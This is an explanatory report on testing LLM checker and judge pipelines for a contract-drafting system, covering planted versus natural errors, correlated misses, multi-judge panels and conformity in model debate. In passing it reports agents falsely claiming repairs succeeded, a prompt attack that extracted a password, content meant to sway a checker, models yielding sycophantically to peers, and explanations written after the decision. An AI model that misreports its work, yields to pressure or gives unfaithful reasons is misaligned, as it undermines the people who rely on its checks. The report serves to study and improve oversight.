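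Ordinary code is often better than a model at catching faults like wrong units. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compares a conventional program with two LLM judges on 553 planted faults in research evidence. The program caught all of them, while the judges caught 62% and 58% from the same evidence. Both judges sometimes said a property held even though the evidence listed a counterexample. A program could also check that each clause cited in a draft exists, leaving B to decide whether the clause supports the answer.

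A checker may also accept a claim of success too readily. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents repair faulty online services. For one test, the researchers changed a task so that a hidden process restored the fault about once a second and no repair could last. They also let the agent's report of "resolved" satisfy the check on its diagnosis, so only the checks on the service itself could stop a false report from passing.

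In 17 attempts at the modified task, agents reported success 11 times, but all 11 of those attempts failed the checks. On the unmodified task, agents repaired the fault and correctly reported it in all 17 attempts. The false reports seem to have been honest mistakes, because each followed a quick test that happened to succeed before the fault returned. Fu and colleagues also confirm for every task that a known good repair passes and doing nothing fails, which is an easy way to find a broken check.

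The contract set could include pairs of drafts that contain the sentence "I have checked this against Schedule 2", where only one draft in each pair agrees with the schedule. The set should also test whether content written to sway a checker can change its verdict, a risk that Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge for SAURON.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Software engineers have long checked their tests by planting artificial faults, or mutants, in a program and seeing whether the tests detect them, a method called mutation testing (*Test vs Mutant*, 2026). *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to an LLM judge by planting errors in valid reasoning traces, because no labels exist for naturally occurring errors.

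According to *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), 5% to 20% of mutants are harmless because they behave exactly like the original program, and no general procedure can identify them all. A lawyer who changes "30 days" to "one month" may likewise have introduced no error. If 20 of the 200 planted errors were harmless, a perfect checker would flag 180 and barely reach the 90% threshold.

The more serious worry is that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only nine of 504 artificial ones. Other models had made most of the real bugs while writing the code. Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. Nobody has measured this gap for contracts. If it were also threefold there,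 a system that missed 10% of planted errors would miss about 30% of natural ones, and 120 wrong answers a month would reach clients instead of 40.

OpenAI's work on critic models shows that planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors had access to a critic model and were supposed to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three tries. The inserted bugs were more severe, and harder for people to spot, than the natural bugs in the study. But the natural bugs were probably easier than average, because a human rater had already noticed each one. The researchers list the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a key limitation.

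These results don't really conflict, since Mahmud's artificial bugs came from mechanical changes, while OpenAI's contractors chose bugs that a critic had missed. To estimate ordinary performance, the contract company's case writers should avoid both methods. In particular, they shouldn't test their errors on B and keep the ones it misses.

Language models may write more realistic faults than fixed rules do. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* cites work in which mutants from language models had a real-fault detection rate 1.8 times that of rule-based mutants. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes a useful way to check realism, by seeing whether the tests that expose real bugs also catch the mutants.

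The company can make a similar comparison using the 40 natural errors its lawyers found when they read 1,000 drafts to test B's calibration. If the system catches 90% of planted errors but only 28 of those 40 (70%), the planted ones are probably too easy, though the margin of error with 40 cases is wide. The company can also collect natural errors more cheaply by giving A questions that lawyers have already answered and keeping the drafts A gets wrong. The report should give the detection rate for natural errors on its own line, because a few dozen of them would have little effect on an average that included 200 planted ones.

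### Fixed sets and adaptive search

Testing two versions of a system on the same fixed set of drafts allows a fair comparison, but it cannot reveal kinds of error that nobody included. An adaptive search uses each result to help choose what to try next.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe an automated search at Microsoft Research that begins with broad coverage and then tests more heavily where failures have appeared. It varies the new tests so they don't become paraphrases of one another. On every AI system with a baseline for comparison, the search found a higher rate of failures than replaying a fixed set of tests did. Zhang and colleagues warn that these rates do not show how common failures are in real use.

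In the contract example, with the mix described earlier, the system misses 5% of errors about leases, 30% of errors about employment contracts and 10% overall. If a search finds this weakness and spends 80 of its 100 tries on employment contracts and the other 20 on leases, it will produce 25 misses on average. Such a search is a good way to find out what is wrong, but 25% would be a very misleading estimate of the overall miss rate.

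The lawyers should confirm each new failure, especially since Zhang and colleagues found that a model that writes effective challenges does not necessarily judge the results reliably. When the case writers add the new kind of error to the next fixed set, they need fresh examples. If they reused only the drafts whose errors the system had missed, the system would seem to improve even if nobody had fixed anything. For example, if it randomly misses a certain error in 10% of runs and the search has collected 20 drafts where it did so, the unchanged system would catch the error in about 18 of them on a second run.

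## Testing whether the models make the same mistakes

The case for a second checker depends on multiplying the two checkers' miss rates. Suppose B and C each miss 10% of material errors, and a flag from either one holds a draft back. If their misses are unrelated, C also misses 10% of the errors that B missed, so only 1% get past both. Of the 400 faulty drafts a month, 4 reach clients instead of 40.

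The multiplication fails if B and C tend to miss the same errors. To measure this, give each checker a 1 for every faulty draft it misses and a 0 for every one it catches. The correlation between the two columns, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they coincide exactly. If B's miss rate is *p* and C's is *q*, the share of errors that both miss is

*p* × *q* + ρ × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

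*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of models that accept the same false claim. With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.4, it gives 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046. So 4.6% of errors get past both checkers, or 18 a month instead of 4. C catches only 54% of what B misses, short of the 60% in the company's plan. C may still be worth paying for, but it catches far fewer of B's misses than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

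### Why separate work still produces shared errors

Two checkers can miss the same errors without any contact, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Eckhardt and Lee showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) for programs that several teams had written separately. The same argument applies directly to checkers.

Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen checker misses error *x*. Two checkers chosen separately both miss *x* with probability θ(*x*)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all errors, and the average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance:

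joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if all errors are equally hard to catch. Otherwise the joint miss rate is higher than the product of the individual miss rates, no matter how carefully the checkers are kept separate.

Suppose half of all errors are easy to catch and half are hard, and each checker misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. Each checker still misses 10% overall, but 0.04% of the easy errors and 3.24% of the hard ones get past both. That averages to 1.64% instead of 1%, or between six and seven errors a month instead of four.

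This amounts to a correlation of only 0.07. Difficulty alone would produce 0.4 only if it were far more concentrated, for example if 22% of errors had a miss rate of 46% and checkers always caught the rest. That could happen with contracts, where most checkers could miss an error that depends on an amendment in a separate file.

B and C are not random draws from one population, though, and they may tend to miss different kinds of errors. Suppose B misses 2% of lease errors and 18% of employment errors, and C does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall when the two kinds are equally common. If their misses are independent within each kind, both models miss the same error only 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent overall. A company choosing a partner for B should therefore look for a model that catches the kinds of errors B tends to miss.

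### Knight and Leveson's experiment

N-version programming was meant to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting a majority vote decide the output. The hoped-for reliability depended on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. The programs were for a simple anti-missile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

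Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

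In one pair of programs, the one from Virginia failed 2,297 times and the one from California failed 936 times. If the failures had been independent, they would have coincided about twice, but they coincided 325 times.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, several students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. The specification was clear on this point, but people tend to overlook the same case. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others.

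Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method at UCLA, and his former students attacked the study for years. They argued that the study's student programmers had followed a casual process, that the problem was too small to allow real diversity, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that UCLA's own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that the UCLA experiments had never tested whether programs fail independently. The most recent one had counted identical faults, but two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group then tested 20 programs, built by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures.

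The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The critics were right that one small problem cannot show how large the effect is elsewhere, but Knight and Leveson had said so in their original conclusions. Their data also show that voting reduced failures. A single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs, while a majority of three failed 0.4 times, about 17 times less often. If failures had been independent, the majority would have failed roughly 0.01 times. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) took a similar view of the field in *Modeling software design diversity*, finding clear evidence of some gain but no agreement on its size.

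Language models now make it cheap to produce many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, working from the same specification.

### Nine judges with two votes

For panels of more than two, a formula from survey statistics turns correlation into an effective number of votes. With *k* judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of *r*,

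effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Nine judges count as nine effective votes if their correlation *r* is 0, and as one if *r* is 1. As the number of judges *k* grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/*r*, so a panel with a correlation of 0.4 can't exceed 2.5, however large it is. B and C, with a correlation of 0.4, count as about 1.4 effective votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Guneet Kohli of Apple published in May 2026, applies the formula to nine judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli tested them on 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations.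 A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Shared difficulty could explain some of this, so Kohli ran a permutation test. He sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labellers had disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors among the items within each group. This keeps each judge's error rate within each group but breaks any other link between judges. In 10,000 shuffles, the average correlation was 0.06, and none came near 0.39. The test assumes that the items people disagree on are the ones that are hard for models. Other items are probably hard for models too, in which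 case part of the remaining correlation is still Eckhardt and Lee's effect. This makes no difference to the user of a panel, because the shared errors get through whatever their cause.

Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error patterns in each difficulty group but voted independently. The last row below comes from RewardBench, a different kind of test in which the judges choose the better of two replies.

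| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Simulated independent panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The best single judge roughly tied with the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. Kohli used the correct answers to pick that judge, which makes it look slightly better than it is, but a lead of 6.5 points on 1,000 items is too large to be due to luck. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges would have made the panel more accurate.

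More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Dawid–Skene, a standard method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone, closed about a tenth of the gap to independent voting on AlphaNLI but made results on MNLI worse. Weighting judges by their known accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Using only the best judge closed 33% to 46% of the gap on the three datasets where that judge led.

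Changing the wording, reversing the answer options and sampling more randomly barely changed the number of effective votes on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94. Having the same developer was a poor guide to which models were most correlated. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models reached only 0.44.

The main weakness is the test material. Language-inference items are often ambiguous, and 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong came from the third on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, no answer had the support of half the labellers, so the "wrong" answer may just be the one a large minority chose. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench has definite answers. But nobody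 knows whether a panel checking for contract errors would be worth two effective votes or four. The judges are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The contract system also differs from this panel in how it combines verdicts. Under majority voting, weak judges can outvote a good one. When a single flag is enough to hold a draft back, adding a checker can never lower the detection rate, though it can raise false alarms. Such a system is limited by the share of errors that all its checkers miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves the corresponding limit for systems that pick one of several models' answers, which can't be right more often than at least one of the models is right. It also shows that estimates from pairwise correlation tend to understate how often all the models fail together, so a tester should count joint failures directly. The gain that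 this limit allows is hard to achieve. Across 67 models from 21 providers, a program trained to choose the right model for each question achieved almost none of it.

### Do better models err more alike?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often models choose the same wrong answer. Their largest dataset has 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. (Random choice is a generous baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.)

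When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for company and, where they knew it, architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

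Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. It uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, the more capable ones were also more similar to their peers from other developers.

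The researchers then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the accuracy of the model under review. One Qwen judge passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The result is a correlation, and the models are old and mostly small, but the mechanism is plausible because a judge that would have made the same mistake is less likely to catch it.

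In the contract company's system, B will tend to approve A's errors if the two models are similar. Planted errors can't reveal this, because a lawyer wrote them, not A. If B misses far more of A's natural errors than of planted ones of similar difficulty, that would suggest B shares A's blind spots.

### Can repeated checking drive errors to zero?

Watts and Sokol (2026) report a result that seems to contradict all this. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, they use many copies of one checker and find that failures fall exponentially as spending rises. In their method, repeated checking with regeneration, a model writes a response and *n* copies of a checker vote on it. If fewer than *k* approve, the model writes a new response and the copies vote again.

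Let *b* be the share of bad responses, and let *P*bad and *P*good be the chances that a bad or a good response gets at least *k* approvals. The share of released responses that are bad is then

*b* × *P*bad / (*b* × *P*bad + (1 − *b*) × *P*good).

If each copy approves 21% of bad responses and 73% of good ones, as in their first task, raising *n* and *k* together makes *P*bad shrink much faster than *P*good. By this estimate, achieving a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost only 50 times as much as not checking. A more careful estimate, which gives each response its own approval rate, is 109 times as much.

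The actual trials were more modest. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved one maths problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. It gave in or went wrong in 62% of cases, and six checkers cut that to 15.6% at 6.6 times the cost. In the second, an attack prompt got an older GPT model to reveal a password in 22% of cases, and checking cut that to 3.2%. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its formula produces the predictions it reports only with a threshold of three.)

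The method assumes a form of independence that is largely true. When copies of one model read the same response with some randomness, they vote independently, each with the same chance of approving it. Adding votes gives a more precise estimate of that chance but doesn't change it. If B approves a certain faulty draft 95% of the time, a hundred copies of B will approve it by about 95 votes to 5.

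Watts and Sokol state that their proof requires the response with the highest approval rate to be safe, and they concede that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible responses is huge. Their estimates also rest on 100 responses to one problem and 50 to another. A sample of 100 can easily miss a type of bad response that makes up 2% of the total, and if the checker tended to approve that type, the failure rate would never get close to one in a trillion.

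Some evidence suggests that such responses are common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, with models attempting each question 50 times. On 77% of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The models tested are no longer current and were answering questions rather than checking drafts, but the results show how consistently a model can be wrong.

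A 10% miss rate can arise in two ways. If B has a one-in-ten chance of missing any error each time it reads a draft, three readings cut the errors it misses from 40 a month to 0.4, although random false alarms would rise from 5% to 14%. If B always misses the same tenth of errors, it still misses 40 a month after three readings. Testers can't distinguish these cases from a single reading of each draft, so they need several.

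### The test procedure

The testers give the same faulty drafts and clean controls to B and C separately. Neither may see the other's review, because agreement that models reach by discussion is a different problem. The results go into an error matrix, with a row for each draft, a column for each checker and a 1 wherever the checker is wrong. For 200 planted errors, the matrix might boil down to this:

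| | C catches | C misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B catches | 169 | 11 | 180 |
| B misses | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The correlation is 0.39, and C catches 11 of the 20 errors that B misses, or 55%. With only 20 misses, the true figure could be from about 32% to 77%, so it's unclear whether C meets the 60% threshold. An efficient way to narrow that range is to run B alone on several hundred more faulty drafts and give C only the ones that B misses.

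Checkers that make the same mistakes let more faulty drafts through but hold up fewer sound ones, so the testers should calculate correlations separately for the two kinds of draft. If B and C each wrongly flag 5% of sound drafts, together they hold up nearly 10% of sound drafts when their false alarms are independent, but only 5% when they flag the same drafts. With more than two checkers, the testers can also use the average correlation to calculate how many independent votes the checkers are equivalent to.

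To find out whether difficulty explains the overlap, the testers can repeatedly shuffle C's results within each of the test set's eight combinations of error and difficulty, counting the joint misses after each shuffle. If the count is often nine or more, the overlap comes from kinds of error that the lawyers have already named, and the company can send those to a person. If it rarely reaches nine, B and C share a weakness that the categories don't capture.

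**All-wrong items.** Someone then has to read the nine drafts that both checkers missed, first checking that each is labeled correctly. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a well-known benchmark that all 37 models got wrong, and in some cases the models agreed with one another because the question was flawed. If the labels are correct, the reader looks for what the drafts have in common. For example, seven of the nine might depend on an amendment in a separate file.

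Next, the testers replace C with a model from a different developer and repeat the test. They should compare how often B and the model paired with it miss the same error, because a lower correlation can mislead. If the new model misses 20% of errors instead of 10%, and the correlation between its misses and B's is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the joint miss rate falls only from 4.6% to 4.4%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 models from five families. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing several candidates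 makes more sense than choosing by family.

The same researchers offer a check that needs no labels. The testers could ask B and C separately to judge two statements, that a lease requires at least 60 days' notice and that it requires less than 60. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false statement. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset.

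An ordinary program, rather than a model, can list every amendment to a contract and hold back any answer that cites a clause an amendment has changed. The testers run it on the drafts that B and C both missed, and on the controls to count its false alarms. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends such rules, along with human review, because they do not share the models' training. It also suggests treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel cases as a possible warning sign. It would be hard to treat every draft the checkers pass this way, since only about one in 500 would be faulty, but a lawyer could read a random sample.

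**The best single checker.** Finally, the pair has to beat the best single model on the same budget. The testers should choose that model using one half of the drafts and make the comparison on the other half, so that a lucky result in the first half doesn't inflate its score. Suppose they choose B, and repeated readings show that it always misses 5% of errors and misses the rest about 5% of the time at random. Two readings by B then miss 5.3% of errors, or 21 a month, while B and C together miss 4.6%, or 18. If false alarms and costs are equal, replacing B's second reading with C improves detection by less than one percentage point. The company's plan requires an improvement of three points, so the company should use B twice.

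## Testing whether disagreement is real and whether it is heard

B and C worked separately in those tests. In the contract system itself, C reads B's review before it argues and D reads both, so a correct objection can still disappear after C has found the error. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes such a loss in a code-checking system, where a reviewer examines a change and a critic challenges the review until the two agree. In one case, the reviewer approved the code and the critic pointed out a real bug, which the researchers confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic withdrew its objection. In another case, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three doubtful ones, and the critic accepted them all and added a guess of its own.

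The dissenter, C, may object to everything or give way to the majority, and the arbiter, D, may ignore a correct objection. Each failure needs its own measure. For needless dissent, testers measure the share of sound control drafts to which C objects. To test whether C gives way, they count how often it changes its answer after reading B's review, with separate counts for changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. For D, they measure the share of correct minority views that reach the final decision.

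Needless objections can also cause D to ignore C. Suppose C correctly objects to 360 of the month's 400 faulty drafts but also objects to half of the 9,600 sound ones. Only 7% of its objections are then correct, so D could dismiss them all and be right 93% of the time. A team that finds D ignoring C should check C's record on clean controls before rewriting D's prompt. It should also check that C is allowed to answer "no objection", because a model that has to object to every draft will invent faults in sound ones.

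### Why a change of answer need not be conformity

Conformity means that a model abandons its answer only because others disagree. Testers can see the change but not the reason for it. The model may have read a good argument, or it may have taken the request to answer again as a hint that it was wrong. Some models also give different answers on different runs.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to separate these causes. Five copies of GPT-4o independently answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate runs, all starting from its first answer. It reconsidered on its own in one run, saw the other copies' answers in another, and saw both their answers and their reasoning in the third.

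The copies changed 37% of their answers when they had nobody to conform to, 47% when they saw the others' answers, and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. Someone who only compared answers before and after the discussion would have attributed all of the changes to it. The copies already disagreed on these questions, so their answers were probably less stable than usual. The rate also depends heavily on the model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, and on the wording. On another set of questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 9% of answers, and a request to reconsider changed 17%.

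Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as conformity only if the model kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. This happened in 960 of 3,277 cases, or 29%. In 295 of the 960 the model went from right to wrong, in 349 from wrong to right, and in 316 from one wrong answer to another. Even this definition may be too broad, because a model that isn't sure of its answer can reasonably give some weight to four other opinions.

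### Answer changes in the contract system

The company's plan compares C's verdicts with and without B's review, and Hao and colleagues' method adds a run in which C only checks its verdict again. The testers use the 200 faulty drafts and their 200 clean controls, and the review from B always approves the draft. (Where B actually objected, they write the approval themselves.) The approval is wrong for the faulty drafts and right for the sound ones. The results might look like this:

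| Draft and C's first verdict | Drafts | Changed when asked to check again | Changed after reading B's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, C objected (right) | 180 | 9 | 36 |
| Faulty, C passed it (wrong) | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Sound, C passed it (right) | 190 | 4 | 1 |
| Sound, C objected (wrong) | 10 | 3 | 6 |

After reading the approvals, C changes 37 verdicts from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right. It keeps 144 of its 180 correct objections, or 80%, well below the 95% in the company's plan. When C checks again without reading the approvals, it drops nine of the 180 and keeps exactly 95%. Instability therefore accounts for all the losses the plan allows, and B's approval accounts for roughly the other 27. The stricter measure covers only the 171 objections that C kept when it checked again. If C dropped 31 of those after reading the approval, its conformity rate would be 18%.

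The approvals cut C's false alarms from ten to five, but they probably do more harm than good. B misses about 40 faulty drafts a month, and in the earlier test C alone caught 55% of B's misses, which would be 22 drafts. If C drops a fifth of those objections, four or five more errors reach D with no objection. The true number could be higher, because the drafts that B really approves by mistake tend to be hard, and C may be less confident about them. Deferring to B also helps little on the faulty drafts that B catches, because D already has B's objection.

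Telling C to stand firm may not help. In the 20% of cases where a switch was most likely, Hao and colleagues added an instruction to answer independently. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The company's plan avoids this problem by having C write its objections before it sees B's review, provided the software passes those objections to D unchanged.

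### What makes a model give way

Testers know the right answers, so they can put one correct model among confidently wrong ones, or the reverse. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o four peers and varied how many were right. GPT-4o ended with the right answer 6% of the time when no peer was right and only 14% when one was, but 61% with two and 89% with three.

Testers can check whether the content of an argument matters by keeping the peer's answer and replacing the rest of its message. In another of Hao and colleagues' experiments, a single peer gave a wrong answer with different kinds of support. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

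| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| A bare claim that it was correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| General text that solved nothing | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The researchers picked these cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates can't be generalized to ordinary debates, and the comparison between models is biased against GPT-4o. Within each column, though, the plausible wrong argument was the most persuasive. Empty text swayed GPT-4o but had the opposite effect on DeepSeek, so the company can't assume that C will react as some other model did.

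A message's influence also depends on who it is attributed to. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) relabelled a peer's text as the model's own earlier opinion. This roughly doubled the probability of the peer's answer relative to its rival in Qwen3.5-9B and almost quadrupled it in Gemma-4-E4B. Moving the text within the prompt had almost no effect. The models also gave more weight to a source's stated track record than to its status, and a professor with a poor record influenced them less than a source with no description.

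Testers also cannot rely on the explanation that a model gives for changing its answer. Batra and colleagues stopped models right after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. When Qwen changed its answer, this early answer already matched its final one in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when it had reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning therefore came after the decision. If C writes that B's reading of clause 12 convinced it, the testers can check by removing that reading from B's review and running C again.

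A model may also state the majority's answer while still representing the facts that support its own. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used questions with a middle step that nobody mentions, such as Spain in a question about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. Models switched in 8% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

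Ni and Zou then translated the model's internal activity into words at the moment it began its second answer. When the model had switched answers, the original middle step appeared among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated place did, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma and 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. They stress that a model can represent a fact without believing it. Reading these hidden answers also gave no reliable gain when copies of a model debated freely, so it isn't yet a way to recover lost objections.

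In the same study, Ni and Zou found that hiding Qwen3.5-4B's own first answer from it raised the share of cases in which it switched from 8% to 89%. Hiding Llama's first answer lowered its share from 90% to 71%. An engineer who removed C's earlier objection from its prompt to save tokens could therefore greatly change C's behaviour.

### Whether the arbiter listens

D can fail even if C holds firm. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studies sycophancy between models, which it defines as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task. One of its measures, the disagreement collapse rate, is the share of questions on which the system did not end with the right answer, counting only questions where the models first disagreed and at least one was right.

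When Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B debated hard multiple-choice questions in front of a judge, the failure rate was 42%. A judge choosing at random between one right and one wrong answer would fail 50% of the time, so this judge was not much better than chance. But the count starts from the debaters' first answers, so it can include cases in which the right debater conceded before the judge ruled. The company's prepared files for D avoid this problem because they fix B's and C's texts.

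Suppose D rejects 85% of the faulty drafts in these files. The testers should remove C's objection and run D again. If D still rejects 80%, it is finding most of the errors itself and C adds little. They should also replace the objection with one of similar length about a different contract. If D rejects as many drafts as it did with C's real objection, it is responding to the presence of an objection and not to its content, and it will probably reject sound drafts too. They can also swap the labels on B's and C's texts. D's prompt may call one model "reviewer" and the other "devil's advocate", and D's rulings should not depend on these labels.

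Together, the tests show where correct objections get lost. Of the 40 faulty drafts that B misses each month, C alone would object to 22. It keeps 80% of those objections, or about 18, and D accepts 85% of those, which stops 15 errors. So 68% of C's correct minority objections reach the final decision. If D accepted every correct objection, about three more errors would be stopped. If C instead kept all of its correct objections, about four more would be. Neither change would stop the 18 errors that C misses on its own.

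### Assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists have compared assigned devil's advocates, the human counterparts of C, with people who really disagree. Charlan Nemeth describes two of these experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, groups of four discussed compensation for an injured person by computer, and the experimenters scripted the messages each participant received from the others. Every participant favoured a low sum. In some groups another member appeared to sincerely want a high sum, and in others that member made the same argument in exactly the same words but had been asked to do so. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their own position.

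In the second experiment, published in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers asked participants to solve a management problem. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position and one known to agree with it. None of the advocates led participants to produce more or better solutions, but the sincere dissenter did. Even an advocate who believed the argument lost this benefit when the others knew the role was assigned.

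Other studies have found more benefit in devil's advocacy. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found better group performance with a devil's advocate than with expert advice and no conflict. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested 201 employees and managers and found that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information. In a summary, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) say that the technique does reduce this bias, but less than real disagreement does. Real disagreement and a devil's advocate may work best together. In Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, groups with both became less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option.

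How far this carries over to models is uncertain. Nemeth argues that people respond differently to someone who is playing a part because that person can't be persuaded to change position. D may or may not do the same. Her experiments also measured people's thinking and the solutions they proposed, whereas the contract company wants to know whether errors get caught. An assigned objection that correctly identifies a wrong notice period is valuable regardless of why it was raised.

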